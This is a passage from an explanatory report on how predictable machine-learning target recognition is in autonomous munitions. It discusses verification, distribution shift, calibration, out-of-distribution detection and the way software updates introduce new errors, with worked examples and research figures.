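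By this arithmetic, the 2013 finding is a poor guide to everyday use. Camera noise is close to random, and an enemy cannot edit pixels inside the seeker, although paint or netting can change what the camera sees. But the finding does show that testers cannot assume, as they would like to, that a correct answer on one frame guarantees a correct answer on every frame that looks the same to a person.

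Researchers have since learned to train networks that resist faint changes, but these networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for several of the best, which sort small colour photographs into ten categories. One labels 83.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a checking program could prove that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2 parts in 255 per pixel. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 parts in 255 labels only 57.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, and the label is proven to stay correct under such changes for 35.5%. Networks trained without this protection label more than 95% of the same ordinary photographs correctly.

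### What verification can prove

The checking programs use formal verification, which, unlike testing, covers every input in a region at once. An engineer specifies the region, such as all frames within two brightness levels of a given frame, and a property, such as a score above 0.9. The program then proves that the property holds throughout the region, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

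For example, a toy network might have a single input, x, and two units that compute h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x). Its output is h₁ + h₂. Suppose the engineer wants a proof that the output stays below 0.15 whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6. Each unit can range from 0 to 0.1, so adding their maximums gives an upper bound of 0.2, which is too high to prove this. The program therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is 0.5 or more, h₂ is 0, and if x is less than 0.5, h₁ is 0. The output is at most 0.1 in both cases, which proves the property.

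Each unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that checking networks of this type is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. They tested their own method on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each of its networks has only 300 units, but these can produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Their checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

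Progress since then has been fast. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which a two-person team built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108. The winner also settled all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million weights, so a network's size alone no longer determines whether a problem can be settled. Much depends on how many units the chosen region leaves undecided, and that number tends to rise as the region gets bigger.

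The regions in the image problems are mostly tiny. In one set, the programs must prove that a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. The best program proved 93 of 100 cases. A munition that flies at 30 metres a second and takes 30 frames a second moves a metre between frames, 100,000 times as far as the camera in that example. The set closest to a seeker's task uses a cut-down object detector and images of 52 by 52 pixels, and the winning program settled 66 of the set's 72 problems. Version B's frames have about 120 times as many pixels as those images.

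Verification can also find instability in networks that score well on tests. The 2026 competition included three networks that read traffic signs, two of which label more than 95% of German test signs correctly. No program could prove that any of the three was stable around any of the chosen images, and the winning program found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases.

The engineer must also define the region mathematically, a limit that faster programs will not remove. An engineer can define "within two brightness levels of this frame" this way, but not "any frame that shows a school bus." Some researchers let a second network generate the variations. One set of problems in the competition tests whether a network that reads handwritten digits can read every slanted version that a generating network produces, and six programs settled all 72 of them. Those proofs cover the generator's slants,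 which may not match the slants in real handwriting. Even if engineers proved that version B's score is stable around each of ten thousand test frames, the crew would still have no proof about a tractor in the snow. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) described neural network verification as an open problem, and the 2026 report repeats that description.

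### Conditions missing from the training data

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to develop and test a system and the data it encounters in use, such as images of snow for a network trained and tested without them. Some shifts are easy to allow for. Suppose version B recognises 96% of armoured vehicles in clear weather and 76% in fog, and the test range was foggy a tenth of the time and clear otherwise. The overall test result is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 76%, or 94%. If the crew expects fog half the time in November, it can predict that recognition will fall to 86%. But if it expects snow half the time and clear weather otherwise, and nobody has tested version B in snow, it can predict only that recognition will be somewhere between 48% and 98%.

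*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) is about this sort of gap. The title refers to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", so a commander can be sure some will happen without knowing which. In UNIDIR's announcement of the study, Holland Michel went further and called the failure modes of autonomous systems unique in being "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

"Unforeseeable" is too strong for the category as a whole. An engineer who knows the training images contain no snow can foresee trouble in snow, and the commander can avoid using the weapon there. But the engineer cannot foresee how the network will fail, such as whether it will miss tanks or attack haystacks. "Unforeseeable" fits shortcuts better, because nobody knows there is a gap to avoid.

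Testing can widen the gap between how a network performs in trials and how it performs elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes a weapon whose training data cover many climates but whose field trials all take place in temperate Europe. Developers who keep adjusting the network until it does well in those trials may make it worse in the tropics, even though it was originally trained on tropical images.

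In a recent trial, Stein and colleagues, most of whom work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured how camouflage affects the detection of military vehicles. They took a detector already trained to recognise everyday objects and trained it further on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They then tested it on photographs of seven of those types with and without camouflage, repeating the training three times and averaging the results. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both naming the vehicle correctly and drawing an accurate box around it, so it is not simply the share of vehicles recognised.

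| Test photographs | Number | Trained on plain vehicles only | With AI-edited camouflage added | With black bars added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 190 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 74.2 | 58.6 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 74.8 | 68.5 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 69 | 75.4 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| All camouflage | 303 | 56.8 | 69.9 | 62.6 |

Camouflage lowered the detector's score, as expected, but the size of the drop was harder to predict. Branches lowered the score by 32 points, while multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several types of sensor, lowered it by 11. To reduce these losses, the researchers used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to a quarter of the training images. The score then rose by 20 points for foliage but fell by more than 4 for multi-spectral covers. That fall may be due to chance, because it is within the variation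 between runs and the multi-spectral photographs show only four types of vehicle.

The photographs were mostly ground-level close-ups, in which the vehicles remained clearly visible. The detector mainly had difficulty telling similar vehicles apart, such as an American M1A2 tank and a Russian T-90. Version B only has to recognise armoured vehicles in general, so it might be affected less than these figures suggest, but a weapon that has to spare its own side's tanks would be fully affected.

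A European trial set an easier task in harder conditions. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detector trained on civilian images. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles in 3,316 frames from military sites in France and Norway, where rain, snow and trees obstructed the view. The frames had never been public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on them. The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100, on a more lenient measure than the camouflage trial used.

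Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. One detector's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial frames and fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on ground-level ones. On a stricter measure, no detector reached 10 for vehicles and people that looked small from the air, which are mostly what a circling munition has in view.

Those scores are stronger evidence against relying on civilian training data than against finished weapons, whose developers would train on military images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training remains crucial. They also point out that some scores were low because a detector left a tank's gun barrel outside the box it drew around the tank, which would hardly matter in an attack. All the aerial frames came from France and all the ground-level ones from Norway, so the trial cannot separate the effect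 of viewpoint from that of location.

An infrared camera like version B's avoids the problem of darkness, but its images can still shift away from those the network was trained on. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes substantial shifts within and between existing collections of infrared drone images, which differ in time of day, altitude, sensor and weather. Developers often do not measure the effect of such shifts. *SULAND v2* (2026), which covers cameras used to detect landmines on the ground, found that few studies in that field had tested detectors under an explicit change of conditions, so published scores do not show which detectors would perform best somewhere new.

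None of these trials involved a weapon in combat, and armies rarely publish such figures. A commander can plan around a known weakness, so a low score does not by itself make a system unpredictable. But developers learned how far the scores would fall only by collecting images of the new conditions, and they cannot do that for conditions nobody has thought of.

### Hand-written software and the Patriot

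Hand-written software surprises people too, sometimes fatally. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado and killed both of its crew, and on 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Patriot misclassified aircraft as missiles using rules that its engineers had written by hand.

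In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, partly because of the aircraft's flight path and partly because it was sending no working identification signal. The soldiers operating the battery accepted the classification and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The inquiry found that the computer's classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

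The Patriot was not an isolated case. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told delegates at the UN weapons talks that companies often release software "with thousands of known and unknown programming errors", and that each correction can change a program's behaviour in ways that only more testing will reveal. Scharre argues that complex systems will inevitably fail over a long enough period, an argument that does not depend on machine learning. Even the programs that check neural networks have faults. The one that came fourth in the 2026 competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

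All this disproves Holland Michel's suggestion that only autonomous systems fail in unforeseeable ways, as well as any claim that weapons with hand-written software are predictable because people wrote it. Hand-written and learned software still differ, because investigators can usually trace a fault in hand-written software to a line of code or a requirement. The Tornado inquiry could name the rule that was too broad and say how to change it. An engineer could then list the other aircraft that the old rule would have matched and check that the new rule excludes them.

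If version B attacked a tractor, an investigator could replay the frame and estimate which pixels raised the score most. Those pixels might belong to the ploughed field. But no single weight would be wrong, so there would be no equivalent of a faulty line of code to correct. The usual remedy is to retrain the network with more images of tractors, which can change its scores for other frames too.

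Engineers also have a better idea of where hand-written rules will fail. Version A is most likely to go wrong near its limits, with vehicles about 5 or 9 metres long or engines about 10 degrees warmer than the ground, so testers can concentrate on those cases. A learned network can fail on a frame that no person would consider borderline. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) expects weapons with AI to share the latent failure modes of self-driving cars, which are faults that stay hidden until particular circumstances trigger them.

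This difference is one of degree, and it shrinks as hand-written programs grow, because a large program can fail when two of its rules conflict in a situation no programmer imagined. The ability to trace a fault declines less as programs grow, but it usually helps only after something has gone wrong. Narrower rules could have protected the next Tornado, but to prevent the March 2003 shootdown, somebody would have had to notice beforehand that the existing rules were too broad.

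## Whether the weapon can tell when it is unsure

Version B would be less dangerous if it held fire whenever its network's confidence was low. The crew still could not foresee how the network would score a tractor in the snow, but if the unfamiliar sight lowered the network's confidence enough, the munition would fly on. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) say the simplest way to handle unfamiliar inputs is to detect them and decline to classify them.

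The proposal works only if the weapon's confidence score matches its real chance of being right, and if unfamiliar objects lower the score or trigger some other warning. Holding fire must also be safe, and the military disadvantage small enough that commanders leave the rule switched on.

### How a network produces a confidence score

Suppose version B's developers retrain it to sort objects into three classes: armoured vehicle, truck and bus. The last layer now produces a total for each class, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and each total can be any number. A formula called softmax turns the totals into scores between 0 and 1:

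pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

If a frame produces totals of 5 for armoured vehicle, 2 for truck and 1 for bus, their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The armoured vehicle score is above 0.9, so the munition dives.

The scores always add up to 1, because the formula divides each exponential by the sum of all three. A combine harvester belongs to none of the classes, but softmax still divides the full 1 among them. Suppose the harvester's totals are 1, −2 and −3, each 4 lower than before. Its scores are again 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the munition dives on the harvester. The scores don't show that all three totals were low, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) explains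 that softmax confidence measures which known class fits an object best, not whether any of them fits.

Version B's original single score has the same weakness. It is equivalent to a softmax over two classes, "armoured vehicle" and "everything else", and the network learned the second class only from the other objects the developers happened to include in the training data.

Version A has no better way to recognise unfamiliar objects. Its engineers could program it to hold fire on anything within half a metre of its length limits, but the 6-metre delivery van would still pass the length check.

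### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

A network is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

Engineers check this by grouping test results by score. Suppose 600 of 1,000 test objects have an average score of 0.95, and the network classifies 540 of them correctly, or 90%. The other 400 have an average score of 0.70, and it classifies 240 correctly, or 60%. The gaps between score and accuracy are 5 and 10 percentage points. Weighted by group size, they average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 points, which is called the expected calibration error.

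A low calibration error doesn't show that a network's scores are reliable in every condition, because the error is averaged over a particular mix of conditions. Suppose that, of the test frames scoring 0.9, five-sixths show dry ground and one-sixth show snow. If the network is right about 98% of the time on dry ground and about half the time on snow, it is right about 90% of the time overall. The 0.9 score is then perfectly calibrated on the test set, but a crew that launches over snow will find it right only about half the time.

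Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were mostly overconfident. One with 110 layers, which sorted small photographs into 100 categories, had a calibration error of 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for an older, much smaller one. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides every total by the same number, T, before applying softmax. Developers choose T using images they kept out of training. With T = 2, the armoured vehicle's totals become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, its top score falls from 0.94 to 0.74, and the munition does not fire. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's error to 1.3 points without changing which category it chose for any photograph.

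The correction relies on the network receiving the same kind of images as before. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating confidence on photographs altered by 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. With every method, both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling did well on undistorted photographs but fell behind other methods on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles, which average the scores of several separately trained networks, gave the best results.

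Ensembles have since done less well on a task closer to what a seeker does. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested detectors that find objects in three dimensions as well as name them. Ensembles of these detectors were poorly calibrated even without a distribution shift, and they also lost accuracy.

In infrared images from drones, some of a detector's apparent overconfidence about tiny targets comes from the rule used to score it. In the images that *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) examines, a person covers 0.09% of the frame on average. In version B's frames that would be about 295 pixels, or a square 17 pixels wide. Testers commonly count a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. If a 17-pixel box is off by 4 pixels both sideways and vertically, the overlap is 41% of that area and the detection counts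 as wrong, though the box is plainly on the person. For a 100-pixel box with the same offset, the overlap is 85%. The paper replaces the rule with one better suited to small objects, which reduces the calibration error, and correcting the scores after training reduces it further.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a system that detects drones and estimates its own uncertainty about their positions. With a colour camera, the estimated uncertainty was higher when the system located the drone inaccurately, but with an infrared camera it was nearly the same for accurate and inaccurate locations, whether the drone looked small, medium or large. This result comes from one design and concerns an object's position, not its identity. But version B's camera is also infrared, so its developers could not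 assume that methods proven on colour photographs would give it a useful measure of uncertainty.

### Confidence about things the network has never seen

An unfamiliar object can get a very high score. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks that, like version B's, set negative totals to zero. Far enough from the training data in almost any direction, such a network behaves like a linear formula, so the gaps between its totals grow in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives a top score of 0.95. At twice the distance, the gap is 6 and the top score is 0.998. Temperature scaling only makes the score rise at a greater distance, and a rule that rejects low scores won't reject the object.

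Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because a pixel's brightness has a maximum and so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the others. Their experiments are more relevant to a camera. A network trained on ten categories of everyday photographs averaged 95% confidence on new photographs from those categories, and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which fit none of them. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the new photographs from those categories also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

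They then trained a network to give low scores to random patterns. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, and it accepted 12% of them, down from before. But on everyday photographs from other categories, its confidence was 76% with or without the extra training. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding an extra class to a network prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, which again means on objects very unlike the familiar ones.

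A weapon's serious mistakes are more likely to involve lookalikes, such as a harvester that resembles a tank. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, describe how classifiers give unjustifiably high confidence to unknown objects that resemble known classes. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* reports that a standard classifier, tested on bird photographs, wrongly accepted 16.3% of birds from unfamiliar species as known ones. Among the unfamiliar birds with confidence scores of at least 0.9, it accepted 44.2%. If a munition dives only when its confidence is above 0.9, the unfamiliar objects it might attack belong to this second group, where the screening is much weaker than the overall figure suggests.

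Researchers have found the same weakness in networks that recognise military vehicles by radar. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) trained networks on five types of vehicle and tested them on others. It concluded that softmax scores were unreliable for spotting the unfamiliar types, and that success with one set of unknown vehicles did not guarantee success with another. A review of the field, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), lists coping with new categories of target as a requirement for such systems.

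### Detectors for unfamiliar objects

Because softmax scores are a poor warning, developers often add a separate check, called out-of-distribution detection. Some methods reuse the network's totals. For example, the "energy" score is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. It is 5.1 for the armoured vehicle above and 1.1 for the harvester, so a threshold of 3 would separate the two objects even though their softmax scores are identical. This check would fail on a harvester that happened to produce high totals.

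Other methods take the list of numbers that the network computes for an object just before its last layer and measure its distance from the lists for the training images. If even the closest list is far away, the detector flags the object. Still other methods change the training, as Hein and colleagues did, by including artificial or unrelated images and teaching the network to give them low scores.

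How well a method detects unfamiliar images depends heavily on which images they are. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) compares methods on a network that identifies types of aircraft, with thresholds set so that each method accepts 95% of photographs of familiar aircraft. The plain softmax score wrongly accepted 27% of unfamiliar images on average. A method called DICE wrongly accepted under 4% of the images in one unfamiliar collection and 77% in another.

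In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for US Navy and Air Force laboratories, tested whether a detector that flags images unlike the training data also shows when a network is about to make a mistake. They trained networks to tell ten types of vehicle apart in simulated radar images with added noise, and set a distance-based detector to flag about 1% of images like those in training. The results below are for the network that did best on real radar images.

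| Test images | Number | Flagged as unfamiliar | Vehicle type correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 10,000 | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 1,345 | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| Real, from similar angles | 1,345 | 32.1% | 87.2% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 114 | 95.6% | 80.7% |
| Photographs of small objects | 7,200 | 100% | No correct answer exists |
| Random noise | 7,200 | 100% | No correct answer exists |

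The detector flagged every photograph and every noise image, but it also flagged nine in ten of the clean simulated images, which the network could classify well. On the real images from similar angles, ignoring flagged images would have discarded 336 correct answers along with 96 wrong ones, and kept another 76 wrong answers. Rainey and colleagues examined four networks closely and found that each misclassified between 8% and 24% of the unflagged real images. They conclude that this kind of detection is not a good proxy for performance. The flags were still somewhat informative, since all four networks were less accurate on flagged real images than on unflagged ones.

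Better engineering will improve these figures, but there is a limit to what it can guarantee. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies detectors whose developers have examples only of the known classes. It proves that no training method can guarantee, for every kind and frequency of unfamiliar object, that the detector will get as close as one likes to the best possible one as the number of examples grows.

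The clearest obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar objects can produce the same frame. Suppose 1% of familiar objects and 10% of unfamiliar ones appear as the same shapeless warm patch. If 2% of all objects are unfamiliar, the patch is probably a familiar object, since 0.98 × 1% is greater than 0.02 × 10%. If half are unfamiliar, it is probably an unfamiliar one. The training data contain no unfamiliar objects, so they are the same in both cases, and the weapon cannot learn from them which answer is right.

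Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar objects don't overlap, because many different boundaries between them fit the same examples. Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened this result, but also proved that detection is learnable when unfamiliar objects stay at least a minimum distance from familiar ones. That is consistent with the perfect detection Rainey and colleagues reported on photographs and noise.

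The theorem therefore rules out a universal detector, but a detector can still be useful. A manufacturer can show that version B's detector catches harvesters, haystacks and school buses by testing it on them. Those tests do not show that it will catch an object nobody thought to include.

### Most flags are wrong when unfamiliar objects are rare

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar objects are uncommon. Suppose version B munitions meet 10,000 objects, and 2% of them, or 200, are unfamiliar. The detector catches 95% of these, or 190, and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 familiar objects, or 490. Of its 680 flags, only 190, or 28%, are correct.

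The table compares this case with three others. The second row uses the average result for the plain softmax score on the aircraft test, and the third shows an invented trade-off in which the crew makes the detector less sensitive.

| Case | Unfamiliar objects | Share caught | Familiar objects wrongly flagged | Flags | Correct flags | Unfamiliar objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 95% | 5% | 680 | 190 (28%) | 10 |
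| Softmax score, aircraft test | 200 | 73% | 5% | 636 | 146 (23%) | 54 |
| Higher threshold for a flag | 200 | 70% | 1% | 238 | 140 (59%) | 60 |
| Ten times as many unfamiliar objects | 2,000 | 95% | 5% | 2,300 | 1,900 (83%) | 100 |

The detector is useful even though 72% of its flags are false. Of all the objects the munition encounters, 1 in 50 is unfamiliar, but among those the detector leaves unflagged, only about 1 in 930 is. Most of the false flags also do no harm, because they fall on familiar trucks and buses that the munition was never going to attack.

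The detector's drawback is that it also flags some real targets. Suppose 1,000 of the familiar objects are armoured vehicles, all of which the network recognises, and 40 of the unfamiliar objects are lookalikes, such as harvesters, that also score above 0.9. The detector makes the munitions pass up 50 real targets. If it catches lookalikes as often as it catches other unfamiliar objects, it prevents 38 of the 40 wrong strikes. The bird results suggest that it will do worse, and if all 10 of its misses are lookalikes, it prevents 30. For anyone who takes the protection of civilians seriously, preventing 30 to 38 wrong strikes is worth the loss of 50 targets.

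It may not look like one to the unit that launches the munitions, because the crew can count the tanks that drove away but not the harvesters that nobody attacked. Raising the threshold, as in the third row, reduces the lost targets from 50 to 10 and makes the flags look more trustworthy, since 59% are now right. But the number of unfamiliar objects that go unflagged rises from 10 to 60, and the crew may not find out until someone investigates a strike.

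The enemy can add to this pressure. If the munition holds fire on anything strange, a tank crew can protect itself by making its vehicle look strange with netting or a plywood frame. Operators who saw the munition hold fire on one real tank after another would have good reason to raise the threshold, just when its network was processing images unlike those in training. Developers could lock the threshold, but then the netting would keep protecting tanks.

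The overall rate of flags may be more useful than any single flag. In the original example, the detector flags about 7% of all objects, and with ten times as many unfamiliar objects it flags 23%. A commander who saw such a jump could stop further launches and find out what had changed. But the munitions would need a way to report their flags, and the change might be harmless, as with Rainey and colleagues' clean simulated images.

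### When holding fire is not safe

Proposals for systems that detect their own uncertainty usually assume that something else can take over. Guo and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its confidence is low, and that a medical program should pass uncertain cases to a doctor. A munition with a working radio link could send the image to an operator, but would then no longer be selecting that target by itself. Without a link, it can only observe the target again or abandon the attack. A second pass from another angle may help, but a network that mistakes a harvester for a tank from one angle may well do so from another.

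Holding fire when unsure is a better rule for weapons that attack than for weapons that defend. A loitering munition can call off an attack fairly safely, provided that it can land or destroy itself away from people. A ship's close-in gun has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile of an unfamiliar type, and if it holds fire, the ship and everyone aboard may be lost. A navy would probably set such a gun to fire when in doubt, so a friendly aircraft on an unusual approach would lose the protection that holding fire gives.

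Even where the rule is safe, it limits the harm from behavioural unpredictability more than it reduces the unpredictability. To say what version B will do about a tractor in the snow, its engineers must now predict both the network's score and the detector's flag. A distance-based detector computes that flag from the same learned network.

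## Differences between training runs and software versions

If version B fails in snow, its developers will probably add images of snow and train it again. This produces a second network, and what testers learned about the first may not apply to it. Even retraining on the same images usually produces a network that gives different outputs for some frames.

### Why the same recipe gives different networks

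Training involves chance in several places. The weights start as random numbers. The training program also shuffles the images and processes them in small batches, and their order affects the result because each batch changes the weights that the next one starts from. Developers can make the starting weights and the order repeatable by fixing the seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. Rounding differences on graphics processors rarely matter in a finished network, but they can grow over hundreds of thousands of training steps because each step builds on the last.

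A toy seeker shows how the starting weights can decide what a network learns. It scores images on two cues, a tank-like shape (x₁) and warm, bare ground (x₂), using w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if not. In the training data, both cues are present in every tank image and absent from all others. The score should be 1 for a tank, so the error on a tank image is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². That error depends only on the sum of the weights, so training changes both by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. Starting weights of 0.6 and 0 therefore become 0.8 and 0.2, while starting weights of 0 and 0.6 become 0.2 and 0.8.

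Both runs give perfect scores on the training images and on any test images from the same range. But a tractor on a ploughed field has the warm ground without the tank shape, so it scores 0.2 in the first run and 0.8 in the second. Developers who suspected that the ground was affecting the score could add training images of tanks on grass and of ploughed fields without tanks. Only a weight of 1 for the shape and 0 for the ground would fit those images as well as the original ones.

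D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data. Such models may still behave very differently elsewhere, and which defect a network has depends on chance. If the training data instead reward a shortcut, every network trained on them should have the same defect, and a field trial of one would reveal it in all of them.

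D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but any two copies disagreed on 16% of the photographs on average. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones, so the developers could not have used it to pick the copy that would handle pixelation best.

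They also used ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. For the 113 categories it shares with ImageNet, average disagreement rose from 24.5% on ImageNet to 50.9% on ObjectNet. Accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, so many of those disagreements were probably between two wrong answers. Thirty larger networks disagreed less, at 9.4% on ImageNet and 25.3% on ObjectNet. But all thirty started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the final stage of training, so networks trained separately from the beginning might have disagreed more.

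The same problem affects confidence scores. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs and differ only in the seed for the last stage of training. The networks' calibration was almost identical on images from the four camera types used in training but clearly different on images from a fifth. If version B's developers retrain it, they cannot assume that a score of 0.9 still means the same as before, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

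In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its early actions determine what it experiences next, which adds another source of variation between runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same settings and different seeds. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average results differed so much that a reader could have mistaken them for results from two different algorithms. A developer who fields the best of ten trained programs can test that program, but repeating the training may not produce another like it.

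### How an update can improve the score and add mistakes

Suppose testers run two versions of the seeker on the same 1,000 objects, and each version correctly classifies 950 of them as armoured vehicles or not. The test report shows 95% accuracy for both, but they could disagree on anywhere from none of the objects, if they make the same 50 mistakes, to 100 of them (10%), if they have no mistakes in common.

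If an update raises accuracy on 1,000 test objects from 95% to 96%, the number of mistakes falls from 50 to 40. All 40 could be on objects that the old version got right, if the update corrected all 50 of the old mistakes. The change in accuracy equals the share of answers corrected minus the share newly broken, so an update that corrects 5% and breaks 4% shows the same one-point gain as an update that corrects 1% and breaks none.

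New mistakes may also cluster in one kind of scene. Suppose a tenth of the test frames show snow, and the old version was right 95% of the time in all conditions. A new version that is right 69% of the time in snow and 99% of the time in the other frames scores 96% overall (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 69%), even though the error rate in snow has risen from 1 in 20 to nearly 1 in 3.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, named these new mistakes negative flips. An older term, churn, covers every answer that changes between versions, including corrections. When Yan and colleagues retrained a small ImageNet classifier from new starting weights, its error rate hardly changed, from 30.24% to 30.29%, but 6.44% of the test photographs were newly misclassified. Replacing AlexNet, a 2012 network, with a much more accurate 152-layer network still left about 3% newly misclassified.

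A seeker with few categories and a low error rate would have fewer flips, since its new errors cannot outnumber its total errors. In the retraining by Yan and colleagues, about a fifth of the new network's errors were new. If the same proportion held for a seeker that misclassifies 4% of objects, an update would newly misclassify roughly 1 object in 120. A confidence threshold would catch only some of these, because negative flips include high-confidence mistakes as well as borderline ones, as *ELODI* (2022) points out.

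### Methods that reduce new mistakes

Developers can train the new network to stay close to the old one where the old one was right. The method that Yan and colleagues propose adds a penalty to the usual training error for each image:

penalty = λ × (α + β·c) × ½‖z_new − z_old‖²

Here z_new and z_old are the two networks' lists of totals before softmax, and c is 1 if the old network classified the image correctly and 0 if it did not. A large β strongly penalizes departures from the old network's correct answers, while a small α lets the new network correct the old one's mistakes with little penalty. λ sets the weight of the whole penalty.

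Adding categories causes more flips than plain retraining, which is a problem for an army that wants its seeker to recognise a new enemy vehicle. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) replaced a network trained on half of ImageNet's categories with one trained on all of them. Their method adds a constant to the new categories' totals during training and removes it afterwards. The old categories must outscore the new ones despite the added constant, so the network learns to separate them by a wider margin. The method also penalises differences from both the old network and a new one trained in the ordinary way.

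| Update | Method | Photographs newly wrong | New network's overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network retrained (Yan and colleagues) | None | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| Same network retrained | Penalty for leaving correct old answers | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| Same network retrained | Ensembles for both old and new versions | 1.70% | 25.98% |
| Categories doubled (Ricci and colleagues) | None | 9.15% | 32.88% |
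| Categories doubled | Wider margins, matching the other networks' totals | 6.02% | 34.12% |
| Categories doubled | Wider margins, matching their softmax scores | 6.09% | 32.76% |

Accuracy falls slightly in most rows and not at all in some. It fell more when Yan and colleagues repeated their experiment on photographs of plants and animals, where the penalty cut flips from 7.77% to 2.71% but raised the error rate from 41.06% to 41.78%. The ensembles made the fewest new mistakes and the fewest mistakes overall, but they have about 16 times as many weights, which is a lot for the computer in a cheap munition to run. Ricci and colleagues avoid this problem but must train an extra network for every update. They trained all the networks in the table from scratch, which produces the most flips, so developers who adjust an existing network should see fewer.

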